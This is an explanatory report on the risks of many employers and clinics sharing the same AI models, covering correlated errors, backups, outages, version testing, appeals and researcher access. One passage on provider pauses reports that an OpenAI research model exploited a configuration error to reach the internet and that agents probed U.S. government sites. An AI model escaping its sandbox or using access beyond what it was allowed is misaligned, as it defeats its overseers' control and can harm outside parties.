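Having employers use different models reduces shared errors only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

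The researchers also asked 20 models to rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between the errors was about 0.65. It was only 0.02 higher if the models came from the same company, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy mattered more, as the correlation rose to about 0.74 if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

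The 0.65 may be too high, because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. If the person rated a good résumé too low, both models would appear to have rated it too high. The newest models in the test also date from 2024. Still, the pattern suggests an employer can't assume two good models will make different errors just because two companies made them.

Kim and colleagues then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With one shared model, 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With 20 employers using 20 different models, about 20% got none, whereas independent random choices would have left out only 0.3%. Using different models removed most of the systemic rejection in this test. Some of the remaining 20% may have been poor candidates.

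A second simulation, in which each employer could hire only one person, had mixed results. A single shared model was worst at matching the best applicants with jobs. Employers did best with the latest model from each company, because the accuracy of those models outweighed their similarity. But applicants who found work got employers they liked better under a single model, since a person whom one employer wanted usually had several offers. A single model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Applying to 30 employers instead of one doubled a person's chance of a job under a single model, but increased it sevenfold when employers chose at random.

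*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that even using a different kind of model may not reduce shared errors much. It compares language models with two products built specifically for making judgements. The two kinds made many of the same mistakes, and combining them brought only small gains, though two products are too few to settle the question.

### Adding a second model

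The effect of a second model on the example screener is easy to calculate. The screener misses 100 of the 400 qualified applicants, or 25%. If a second model also misses 25%, the share that both miss is:

0.25² + *r* × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.0625 + 0.1875*r*

Here *r* is the correlation between their misses. At 0 the misses are independent, and at 1 both models miss exactly the same people.

| Correlation of misses (*r*) | Share of qualified applicants missed by both | Number out of 400 |
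|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 40 |
| 0.6 | 17.5% | 70 |
| 1 | 25% | 100 |

If the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.6, the second model finds 30 of the applicants the first one missed, compared with 75 if the errors were independent. Kim and colleagues found a correlation close to 0.6 for résumé ratings, but they measured errors in scores rather than missed applicants, so their figure is only a rough guide.

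An employer can estimate *r*, the correlation between the two models' errors, from past applicants it knows to be qualified. If each model misses 50 of 200 such applicants and both miss the same 35 (17.5%), *r* is 0.6. The plausible range is about 0.47 to 0.73, so the second model would accept about 20 to 40 of every 100 qualified applicants the screener misses. With only 50 past applicants, the range for *r* would be about twice as wide. The employer should also ask both providers which language model they build on, because two products may use the same one.

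If two employers use different but equally accurate models, neither employer loses anything, and qualified applicants get a second chance. Running both models is harder for a single employer. If *r* is 0.6 for both qualified and unqualified people, the two shortlists together contain 732 different applications, 330 of them from qualified people. Recruiters would have to read 22% more applications than with one shortlist to find 30 more qualified people.

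If the employer can read only 600 applications, it could take the 468 people on both lists and draw the other 132 at random from the 264 people on just one. The 600 would again include about 300 qualified people, so the benefit stays at 200. The employer would be paying for two tools, but the second would only change whose applications are read, not how many of those people are qualified. Applicants would benefit more if a different employer bought the second model.

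### Different criteria, lotteries and fresh scores

Employers that share a provider can still ask it to assess different things. The pymetrics models already differed by position, but they drew on largely the same games, so changing the weights isn't enough. An employer could add its own evidence, such as a short task from the job. Hedden and Raghavan argue that competition encourages this, because an employer with new information can find good people its rivals overlook. The criteria must still predict performance, since an employer that picks odd ones just to be different will hire worse people. A long task may also drive applicants away.

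A cheaper way to reduce shared errors is to hold a lottery among near-equal applicants. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that organisations should include some randomness when they use machine learning to distribute something scarce. Hedden and Raghavan say this argument draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with weaker claims should still have some chance. They reply that fairness may instead require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. That objection is much weaker when two applicants' scores differ by less than the tool's random variation.

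In the example, the screener could accept its top 500 applicants outright and fill the last 100 places by lottery from the next 200. Without a lottery, it would accept all 100 people just above the cut-off, 25 of whom are qualified. If 20 of the 100 just below the cut-off are qualified, the lottery selects 22.5 qualified people on average. The benefit falls from 200 to 197.5, so the retained benefit is 0.99.

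If five employers use the same screener on the same applicants without lotteries, all five read the same 100 applications from this group and nobody reads the other 100. With a separate draw at each employer, the chance that no employer reads a given application is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so about 194 of the 200 are read at least once. This works only if the provider makes a new draw for each employer, because reusing one draw would lead all five to reject the same people. A lottery near the cut-off also doesn't help a good applicant whom the model has placed far below it.

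For those people, a limit on reusing old scores may help more. Someone who plays the pymetrics games while ill could carry a poor result for almost a year. The formula for two models also gives the share of qualified people who would fail both the games and a retake, if each attempt wrongly fails 25% of them. If most of these errors come from a bad day and *r* is 0.2, 10% fail both times. If the games consistently score certain people too low and *r* is 0.9, about 23% fail both times, and the provider needs a different test.

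Retakes use applicants' time and reward practice, so a provider might allow one retake after 60 days and use the newer result. It should not keep the better result, because that would favour people with time to try again. Bommasani and colleagues did not test a shorter waiting period, and the right length depends on how much scores change between attempts.

### Shared errors in medicine

The main defence of shared hiring algorithms carries over poorly to medicine. It relies on the fact that when a screener wrongly rejects one applicant, another person gets the job, whereas no other patient gains when a clinic tool misses a wrong prescription. The defence does apply where patients compete for something scarce, such as places in a care programme, but then a shared tool can pass over the same patient at every hospital. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future research because its structure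 is so different.

The drug-name test by Chen and colleagues provides some evidence on whether medical models fail together. GPT-4 complied with all 50 mistaken requests. A clinic that used Llama3-8B, from another company, to check GPT-4 would have received a warning in only three of those cases, compared with 21 if it had used Llama3-70B. The models are old and the test covers a single type of mistake, but the choice of second model clearly affected how many mistakes the check would have caught.

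Patients are most exposed to shared errors when they seek a second opinion. The example clinic tool misses 40 of 100 treatment errors, and a second clinic that enters the same facts into the same tool will miss the same 40. A different tool with the same miss rate would miss 16 of those 40 if the two tools' misses were independent, and about 30 if *r* were 0.6.

A clinic could also run both tools itself. With *r* at 0.6 for both correct and false flags, they would together flag about 70 errors a day instead of 60, and raise about 62 false flags instead of 45. If clinicians still acted on 70% of the correct flags, they would avert about 49 errors instead of 42. But if the extra alerts pushed that share below 60%, they would avert fewer errors than with one tool. The clinic could instead use the second tool only for prescriptions where a missed error would do the most harm.

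One advantage of sharing a tool is that if one clinic discovers that the tool overlooks a drug interaction, the provider can correct the error for every clinic at once. For this to work, clinics need a way to report errors to the provider, and the provider has to tell the other clinics what it found so that they can look for patients already affected.

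## Keeping the service running when a provider fails or changes its model

A provider that can correct a tool for every clinic at once can also break, change or withdraw it for all of them. How much warning users get depends on which of these happens.

| Event | What the user notices | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Error messages or no answer | None |
| Withdrawn access | The provider refuses all requests | None, or a notice period |
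| Changed model behind the same name | Possibly nothing, because the answers still look normal | Often none |
| Retired model | The model stops working on an announced date | Usually weeks or months |

### Outages

On 10 June 2025, a routine update to OpenAI's servers restarted a network program and left the affected machines without a network connection. OpenAI reports that availability of its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, fell to 75%. Errors in ChatGPT were most common from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. in California, which is noon to 6 p.m. in Nairobi, where AI Consult runs on an OpenAI model.

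A partial outage can affect most visits. Suppose a tool checks each visit's note four times and one request in four fails at random. Only about 32% of visits (0.75⁴) get all four checks. The tool should mark a failed check "not checked", the same mark it uses for withheld advice.

Published availability figures are a poor guide to what one clinic will experience. OpenAI notes that its figures are averages across all models and customer types, and that an individual customer's availability may differ. A clinic should therefore record its own failed requests.

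### Withdrawn access

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, about 18 days later.

A notice clause would not have helped, because the order left Anthropic no time to give notice. But the company's other models kept working, according to its statement quoted in *13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026). A clinic that had already tested an older Anthropic model could have switched to it the same evening.

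Commercial disputes usually leave more time. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of ownership, and that OpenAI did not trust the new owner to keep to its terms. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, and withheld future models during that period.

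The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November, the day it was due to end, without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps the models in the product, now called Grok Build, and adds protections on how SpaceX may use them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Even so, Cursor's users spent three months unsure whether to switch because of a dispute they weren't part of. An employer that buys a screener built on another company's model is exposed to the same uncertainty.

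In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and restricted its internal use of them after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Neither that report nor NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* mentions any customer losing service. But OpenAI expects to pause again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). A pause could delay a new model, so a clinic should not rely on an unreleased model to replace one that is about to be retired.

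### Two failures in American health care in 2024

One supplier's failure can disrupt many hospitals at once. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes insurance claims and pharmacy payments, and the company disconnected its systems. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the following month and found that 94% had suffered financially and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. The hospitals assessed these effects themselves while the association was asking for government help, and the 74% figure doesn't measure how many patients were harmed.

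In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to look for the effects at 2,232 American hospitals and found disrupted services at 759 (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, at least 239 directly supported patient care.

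Both studies show that a hospital can lose a clinical service because of a supplier outside medicine. However, neither failure involved clinical AI, and neither study shows how well clinicians work when an AI tool becomes unavailable.

### Changed and retired models

Providers often offer a model under both a general name, which switches to newer versions, and a dated name, which stays with one version. A tool that uses the general name can suddenly start giving different advice. The first safeguard is therefore to use the dated name.

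Even when an employer keeps using the same model version, the provider can change the filters around it. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it had a new filter against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter blocks more harmless requests during routine programming work. The company notifies the user and sends each blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8. An employer that used Fable 5 to mark programming tests could therefore have had two models marking applicants for the same job. It would know which applicants were affected only if its software stored the notices.

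A fixed version also lasts only until the provider retires it. The trials of AI Consult tested a tool built on GPT-4o, and their results would not automatically apply to the same tool with a different model. The clinic needs a way to compare the replacement with the model it has been using.

### Testing a new version on local cases

The clinic can keep a test set of its own past visits, with names removed and the right answers agreed by clinicians. A random sample would contain too few treatment errors, so the clinic should include extra visits with errors. Suppose the test set for the example clinic tool has 200 visits with an error and 300 without. The current version flags 120 of the 200 (60%) and 15 of the 300 (5%), the same rates as in daily use.

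Before looking at a new version, the clinic runs the current one twice to see how much its answers vary, and decides how much change it will accept. The limits in the table are invented examples, and a clinic would set its own.

| Check | Limit | Current version | New version | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 200 | At least 110 | 120 | 126 | Yes |
| False flags, out of 300 | At most 24 | 15 | 18 | Yes |
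| Recommendations that change, out of 500 | At most 50 | 10 on a repeat run | 65 | No |
| Dangerous errors that only the new version misses, out of 40 | None | – | 3 | No |

The new version flags 126 errors, compared with 120 for the current version. It finds 28 that the current version misses, but misses 22 that the current version finds. McNemar's test gives (28 − 22)² / 50 = 0.72, so the improvement could easily be chance. Three of the 22 newly missed errors are dangerous, which the totals don't show.

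The clinic should keep the current version while clinicians review the 65 changed recommendations. It might then accept the update and add a separate rule to catch the three dangerous errors. That rule would need the same approval as any other change to the settings. If the provider is about to retire the current version, the clinic can run a competitor's model on the same 500 visits.

Passing the test would not prove the new version safe, because even if it missed none of the 40 dangerous errors, its true miss rate for such errors could be as high as 7%. The clinic should add new cases as staff discover mistakes, and replace old ones when treatment guidelines change. It should also withhold the answers from the provider, which could otherwise tune the tool to the test.

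A smaller nightly test can detect unannounced changes by rerunning 50 of the cases and comparing the results with stored answers. If about 2% of answers normally vary, an alarm set at five or more changed answers would go off by chance only about once a year. An update as large as the one in the table would change six or seven answers on average, and the test would detect it on the first night about 80% of the time.

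Employers can do the same with past applications. They should never change the model during a hiring round, because scores from two versions may not be comparable.

### What an outage costs and what a backup recovers

A provider that promises 99.5% availability can be down for about 44 hours a year (0.5% of 8,760) without breaking its promise. The example clinic tool averts 42 errors a day, or 15,330 a year. If outages are spread evenly over visits, 44 hours of downtime would cause the tool to miss about 77 of those errors (0.5%).

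This figure depends heavily on when the 44 hours fall. If the clinic opens for ten hours a day and all 44 hours fall within opening times, the tool is unavailable for 1.2% of visits and the loss is about 184 errors. If they all fall at night, the clinic loses nothing.

A backup that is 80% as good as the main tool recovers about 61 of the 77 errors if it works whenever the main tool fails and takes over immediately. If the 44 hours consist of 11 four-hour outages and staff need half an hour to switch over each time, the backup runs for seven-eighths of the outage time and recovers about 54 errors.

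Losing access for a long time is much worse. An 18-day suspension like Fable 5's would lead to 18 × 42 = 756 errors at the clinic, about as many as ten years of ordinary outages. A backup ready on the first day would prevent 605 of them. If the clinic needed ten days to find, connect and test one, it would prevent only 269. Most of the value of preparing a backup may therefore come from rare, long interruptions.

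The example employer can often wait. A four-hour outage delays its shortlist but doesn't change who is on it. If it can't wait 18 days, it should use the backup to score all 2,400 applications, including those the main screener already scored, so that everyone faces the same test. With a backup 80% as good, the benefit of that round would be 160 instead of 200.

### Choosing a backup that does not share the fault

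A second product from the same company may fail at the same time. BTW Media describes an OpenAI incident that affected 18 listed components (12 in the API, two in ChatGPT and four in Codex, its programming tool), though this count doesn't measure how many requests failed. A different Anthropic model would have been enough during the Fable 5 suspension, but a clinic can't know in advance which kind of failure it will face.

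Two competing companies can rent computers from the same cloud provider. If each tool is down for 0.5% of the year and their failures are independent, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of the main tool's downtime comes from a cloud provider that both use, they are down together for almost nine hours, and the backup recovers 49 errors instead of 61.

Buying the same model through a second cloud protects against a failed data centre, but not against the developer suspending the model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it did so for all users, including those who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The clinic should ask both providers which model, cloud region, login service and network connection each tool needs. It should also check its own systems, since neither tool can help if the clinic's only internet line fails or its patient records are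 offline.

For this reason, a simpler tool on the clinic's own computers can be worth having. It might check doses against a child's weight and compare prescriptions with recorded allergies. If it is half as good as the main tool and works in every outage, it catches about 38 of the 77 errors. The cloud-based backup that is 80% as good does better only if it shares less than 37.5% of the main tool's downtime. The clinic should run either backup through the same local test set as the main tool, and staff should switch to it for part of a day at least once a year. Half a day on the 80% backup means missing about four errors, but the exercise is worthwhile because it can reveal problems such as an expired password.

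### Loss of skill

When both tools fail, the clinic depends on its staff's unaided skill, which regular use of AI may weaken. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

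The study did not randomise doctors or patients, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting growths on a screen is also a different skill from choosing a treatment. Users might even learn from a tool that explains its warnings. Korom and colleagues saw signs of this in Kenya, where clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer initial red alerts as their study went on.

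A small loss of skill could still do more harm than all the outages combined. If clinicians who rely on the example tool came to make 110 treatment errors a day instead of 100, the tool would still avert 42% of them, or about 46, leaving 64 errors a day instead of 58. This would add more than 2,000 errors a year, even if the tool never went down. Compared with clinicians who had kept their skills and had no tool, the benefit would fall from 42 to about 36 fewer errors a day, a retained benefit of 0.86. During an outage, all 110 errors would reach patients.

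Working without the tool keeps clinicians' skills in use, but switching it off with real patients for half a day each month would let through about 252 errors a year, more than three times as many as outages do. Practice on old notes avoids these errors. Clinicians can work through 20 past visits every few months without the tool's advice, and the clinic can compare their scores over time and with those from before the tool arrived. New staff need this practice most, because they may never have learned to do the work unaided. The sessions can also cover practical matters, such as where to find the paper dosing charts and who decides to stop using the tool.

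### Notice periods and getting the data out

The contract should require the provider to announce retirements, new versions and changes to filters in advance, and to report outages promptly. The clinic should get at least as much notice as it needs to change provider. If choosing, connecting and testing a replacement takes 120 days, the 76 days' notice that Cursor received would leave the clinic without a tool for 44 days and cause about 1,850 errors. The clinic needs less notice if it has already tested a backup.

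If the tool is built on another company's model, the clinic should ask what happens if that company ends its contract with the tool's provider. A separate account with the model company can help, but only if the tool lets customers connect their own account. Under OpenAI's original plan, Cursor's users could have kept using supported models this way, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). A separate account doesn't help if an order suspends the model for everyone.

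The clinic also needs to export its data in a form that another tool can read. The export should include past recommendations, clinicians' responses, cut-offs, local rules and the test set. For a hiring screener, it should also include the written criteria and the applications still under review. The clinic or employer should make this export regularly and store it outside the provider's systems, since a provider that has failed may be unable to produce one. Loading the latest copy into the backup during the yearly practice will show whether anything is missing.

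## Giving applicants, patients, staff and researchers ways to correct errors

The records that protect a clinic or employer when a provider fails are also useful to the people they describe. An applicant knows when a job ended and a parent knows roughly what a child weighs, so they can spot mistakes that testing or a busy reviewer would miss. To get those mistakes corrected, they need to see the information, and someone needs to act on what they report.

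### Three kinds of notice

Suppose a job requires five years' experience and an applicant has eight, from 2016 to 2024. The screener misreads the last year as 2018 and rejects the application.

| Notice | Example | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | "We use software to help review applications." | Ask for a person to look at the application |
| Reasons for the decision | "You have less than five years' experience." | Suspect a mistake without knowing where it is |
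| Data used | "Software engineer, 2016 to 2018." | See the wrong date and correct it |

Applicants need to see the data to find a mistake in it. They also need the reasons for the rejection, because a long list of data doesn't show which entry mattered. Reasons also let them challenge a rule when every fact is right, for example if the employer ignored part-time work. The employer should therefore send both the data and the reasons with the rejection. A general notice should come before the application, as some laws require, including the Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*.

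The reasons given for a decision must come from the calculation that produced it. A language model that explains a decision afterwards can give a plausible reason that played no part in it, as Karvonen and Marks found when they changed applicants' names. Changing one fact and running the screener again is more reliable. If the application passes with eight years' experience and fails with two, the years of experience decided the result.

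Patients can also check facts in their records. Suppose 10 of the 40 treatment errors that the example clinic tool misses each day involve a wrong weight, allergy or medicine in the record. If patients check these facts on a printed slip while they wait and spot 4 of the 10 mistakes, the tool can flag those 4 errors. Clinicians act on 70% of correct flags, so the clinic averts 44.8 errors a day instead of 42. Patients can't confirm laboratory results, so the clinic still has to check those.

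### The claim that applicants should see their scores

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, a California company whose software ranks applicants for employers such as Microsoft and Chevron, could decide whether some American applicants have a right to see the data and scores used to rank them. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued on 20 January 2026 after they applied for jobs through Eightfold's system and got no interviews. They allege that Eightfold gathered data from social media and other sources, scored applicants from zero to five, and never showed them the results or let them dispute errors. They do not claim that the software was biased, according to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*.

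The case against Eightfold relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law on companies that compile reports about people for lenders, landlords and employers. If the act covers Eightfold, the company may have to get applicants' authorisation and let them see, dispute and correct information before an employer rejects them, as National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) explains.

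An Eightfold spokesperson told Reuters that the company's software uses only information from candidates and employers and does not scrape social media (Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). In court, Eightfold argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

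TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports Eightfold, arguing that a firm that sells database software does not become a consumer reporting agency just because customers store personal data in it. The comparison is weaker if the software also produces a new judgement about each person. In 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that algorithmic scores used in hiring were probably consumer reports, but it later withdrew that guidance.

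The case has moved from a California court to a federal one, which had not yet ruled on dismissal when Eightfold filed its reply brief. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reported the filing on 9 July.

Even if the plaintiffs win, a right to see the score may help applicants less than a right to see a credit report helps borrowers, because an applicant can't disprove a score of 2 out of 5 the way a borrower can prove that a listed debt doesn't exist. The same is true of a label such as "introvert", which Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives as an example of the software's output. Applicants need the facts behind the score. If no fact could disprove a label, the employer should ask whether the job requires it.

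### Grades that residency applicants could not see

Medical graduates in the United States compete for hospital training posts called residencies. Many residency programmes review applications in Cortex, a tool made by the company Thalamus. Many used it for the first time in the season that began in autumn 2025, because a partnership with the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) made it free to participating programmes.

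Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales. At some schools, 5% of students receive honours in a core clerkship (a required hospital placement), while at others nearly all do. Cortex, Thalamus' software for reviewing applicants, uses text recognition to copy grades from each transcript and shows how they compare with other students' grades. Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025) acknowledges that Cortex displayed some wrong grades and blames poor-quality or misaligned documents. The original transcripts stayed correct and available, and reviewers could not filter or automatically reject applicants by the copied grades.

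Thalamus had received ten reports of wrong grades among more than 4,000 customer inquiries. This is weak evidence that errors were rare, because the inquiries came from customers, and the applicants could not see the copied grades. The company also says that reviewers found the right grade in every reported case, but a reviewer who never opened the transcript would not have noticed an error to report.

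After the reports, Thalamus hid disputed grades until staff had confirmed them, compared the output of three language models, and checked the results against about 20,000 grades. It now puts accuracy above 99.3%. If an applicant has seven grades and each has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong grade is:

1 − 0.993⁷ = 0.048, or about 5%

Errors probably cluster at schools whose transcripts are hard to read, so fewer applicants would be affected, but some would have several wrong grades.

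Thalamus' first notice, *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), advised applicants not to contact programmes about their transcripts. Thalamus did not email every applicant because it wanted to avoid panic, and later apologised to those who would have liked a wider announcement. It had already published its method, but applicants can't tell from a description of how software reads transcripts whether it misread theirs.

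One applicant, Chad Markey, tried to work out what Cortex did. A law firm's article on Mondaq, based on a report in *WIRED*, says that he got only rejections while similar candidates got interviews. His application attributed a leave of absence to "personal reasons", although he had been treated for a life-threatening illness. He used AI coding tools to rebuild a system from the company's patents and tested it on 6,000 invented applicants. The rebuilt system strongly favoured medically accurate descriptions of a leave over "personal reasons".

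| Claim | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex displayed some wrong grades | The company's own account | The errors occurred |
| Describing a leave as "personal" lowers a score | Markey's rebuilt system | This is true of his system |
| Cortex scored Markey this way | An inference from the patents | Unproven, and Thalamus denies it |
| The wording cost him interviews | His rejections | Unproven |

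A patent describes something a company could build, which may differ from the product it runs. Other descriptions of Cortex support the denial. The AAMC, a partner of Thalamus, says the company does not use AI to score applications. Ahmed, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *AI Transforms Otolaryngology*, report that Cortex makes no automated rank lists and that programmes build their own scorecards. However, the AAMC also says Cortex uses AI to read personal statements for signs of interest in an academic career. Such a label could influence a reviewer even without an automated score.

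Markey also requested his data under a state privacy law. A complete record of what Cortex extracted and displayed about him would answer his question better than any simulation. Thalamus promised a portal where applicants and schools could see and confirm the copied grades, from the season that opened in July 2026. A product overview that Thalamus (2026) gave to radiology coordinators that August lists several features for applicants but not the portal. The overview was for programme staff, so the portal may exist even though it isn't listed.

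### How an appeal works

An employer can build the same check into every rejection:

1. The rejection message gives the reasons and the facts used, with a link for corrections and a deadline, such as five working days.
2. The applicant marks the wrong fact. A recruiter compares it with the original application and asks for proof only if the application doesn't settle the matter.
3. The software scores the corrected application with the same version and cut-off as before.
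4. An applicant who is still rejected can ask for a review by someone who took no part in the first decision and has the authority to reverse it. The reviewer reads the application before seeing the score.
5. The applicant gets an answer with reasons while the job is still open.

The last step requires the employer to keep a few interview places free until the appeals close. The employer should also distinguish corrections from additions. Fixing a misread date restores what the applicant submitted, but accepting a certificate earned after the deadline would give that applicant an advantage over the others.

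### What appeals cost

If 5% of the example screener's 1,800 rejected applicants appeal and each appeal takes ten minutes to review, the 90 appeals take 15 hours. Recruiters already spend 20 hours reading the 600 shortlisted applications at two minutes each, so the appeals increase their work by 75%. If 20% appealed, the reviews would take 60 hours, as long as it would take to read all 1,800 rejected applications at two minutes each.

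Correcting factual errors first reduces the number of decisions a person has to review. Suppose 60 of the 90 appeals dispute a fact and 30 dispute the judgement. After rescoring, 12 of the 60 applicants who disputed a fact reach the shortlist, 33 accept the new result, and 15 still want a person to review the decision.

| Task | Applications | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the disputed fact and rescore | 60 | 2 | 2.0 |
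| Read those that now reach the shortlist | 12 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Review the decision in full | 45 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total | | | 9.9 |

This saves about a third of the time, and everyone keeps the right to a human review. If the employer pays for the extra hours, ten of the 90 people are qualified, and the process finds them all, the benefit rises from 200 to 210. If recruiters instead take the time from their normal reading, they skip 297 shortlisted applications. Even if only a quarter of those come from qualified people, the employer loses 74 qualified applicants and gains ten, so the benefit falls to 136, a retained benefit of 0.68. An appeals process therefore needs its own staff time.

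Appeals are also an inefficient way to find overlooked talent. In 15 hours, recruiters could read 450 randomly chosen rejected applications and expect to find 25 qualified people. The reason to offer appeals is that they give a wrongly rejected person a remedy and can expose the cause of the mistake.

### From one complaint to a repair

Correcting one application leaves the same fault in others, so the employer should record the cause of each confirmed error. Suppose recruiters confirm errors in 40 of the 60 disputed facts, and 16 of those errors involve two-column résumés. Only 150 of the 2,400 applications use that layout, so if layout made no difference, it would appear in about two or three of the 40 errors. The employer should repair the software, add some of the two-column applications to its test cases and rescore all 150, so that the repair also helps people who never appealed.

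Complaints can't show how common errors are, because many people don't complain, as the UnitedHealth appeals illustrate. An employer should therefore keep reading a random sample of rejected applications even if it receives no appeals.

### Whether explanations help people cheat

Employers may worry that applicants who know why they were rejected will write whatever gets them past the screener, and some would. An applicant who learns that the screener found no SQL experience might add SQL to the next résumé without knowing how to use it.

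Secrecy gives limited protection, though. Job adverts already list the main requirements, and some applicants hide lists of skills in their résumés even when the employer has explained nothing. Disclosure also lets an applicant who knows SQL but forgot to mention it correct the omission. A work sample or an interview question can distinguish that applicant from one who falsely claims to know it.

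The objection to disclosure is stronger for details that are easy to copy and hard to check. If a screener favoured one description of a medical leave over another, publishing the rule would let every applicant use the favoured one. But that rule measures wording instead of ability, so the employer should remove it. The employer can reasonably keep test answers and fraud-detection settings secret from applicants while letting an independent auditor see them.

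If rescoring were unlimited, applicants could also cheat by requesting it repeatedly. Scores vary between runs, so if an application just below the cut-off has a 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). The software should therefore rescore an application only after a recruiter has confirmed that a fact was wrong.

### Staff who can stop the tool

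Clinicians and recruiters may notice a fault before any applicant or patient complains, so at least one person on each shift should have authority to stop the affected function without asking a manager. The decision is easier when written rules list the conditions for stopping, such as advice appearing in the wrong patient's record or two dangerous recommendations in one day.

False alarms do little harm by comparison. If the example clinic is open ten hours a day, needlessly stopping the whole tool for two hours lets through about eight errors. One such stop a month adds about 100 errors a year, and the clinic still keeps more than 99% of the tool's benefit.

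Staff won't use this authority if they expect punishment. They need a way to report problems to someone outside the team that bought or manages the tool. Confidential reports are usually more useful than anonymous ones because the investigator can ask follow-up questions. The employer should check several months later whether people who reported faults have received worse shifts or reviews.

Some faults are too rare for one clinic to recognise. If a fault appears once in 100,000 visits, the example clinic sees it about every 100 days and may treat it as a single odd case. If a hundred clinics of that size share their reports, together they see about one a day. A useful report includes the software version, the input with names removed, the output, any harm, and how staff discovered the problem.

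The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from AI systems, but applicants who never learn why an employer rejected them can't submit one. A high number of reports also doesn't prove that a tool is unusually dangerous, because clinics that encourage reporting will submit more.

Applicants, patients and workers can also help decide what counts as an error. In October 2025, Thalamus said it was forming an advisory board of students, medical schools and residency programmes. Its general page on AI describes a planned board of physicians, ethicists and technologists, with no mention of applicants. Membership matters because a reviewer who can open the transcript in one click may see a misread grade as a small inconvenience, while an applicant may see it as a lost interview. To have any influence, such a board needs to see the error counts and get written answers to its requests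 for changes.

### Access for independent researchers

A person can dispute one decision but can't see a pattern across thousands of them. Companies can let researchers look for these patterns by sharing their records, as pymetrics did. Bommasani and colleagues received data on real applications under an agreement that did not allow pymetrics to edit, restrict or veto their research. The researchers had to keep proprietary information confidential, and they discussed how to clean the data with the company's data scientists.

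Outsiders could not have done this work without this access. Researchers who study one employer can't follow applicants to the next, those who send out fictitious applications can't see the algorithm, and those who audit the code can't see what happens to real applicants. The freedom to publish also mattered, because the researchers found adverse impact in individual positions that the company's pooled analysis had missed.

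The arrangement still depended on the company's consent, and a provider with more to hide could refuse. It was also far too slow to help the people in the records, since the data ended in December 2022 and the researchers presented their results in June 2026. Their access had expired in December 2025, so they would probably need a new agreement to test whether a repair worked. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to create new routes for independent research. A deployer can start by writing researcher access into its contract with the provider. The contract can give the provider a short, fixed period to object to the release of personal data or trade secrets, but not to the findings.

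### Evidence that corrections change outcomes

The clearest example of research changing a system is the new target that Obermeyer and colleagues developed with the maker of the medical-spending algorithm. The new target removed most of the bias in the scores, but its effect on patients' health is unknown. Penda adjusted AI Consult's alerts in Kenya, but it also made several other changes, so the effect of that adjustment alone is unclear.

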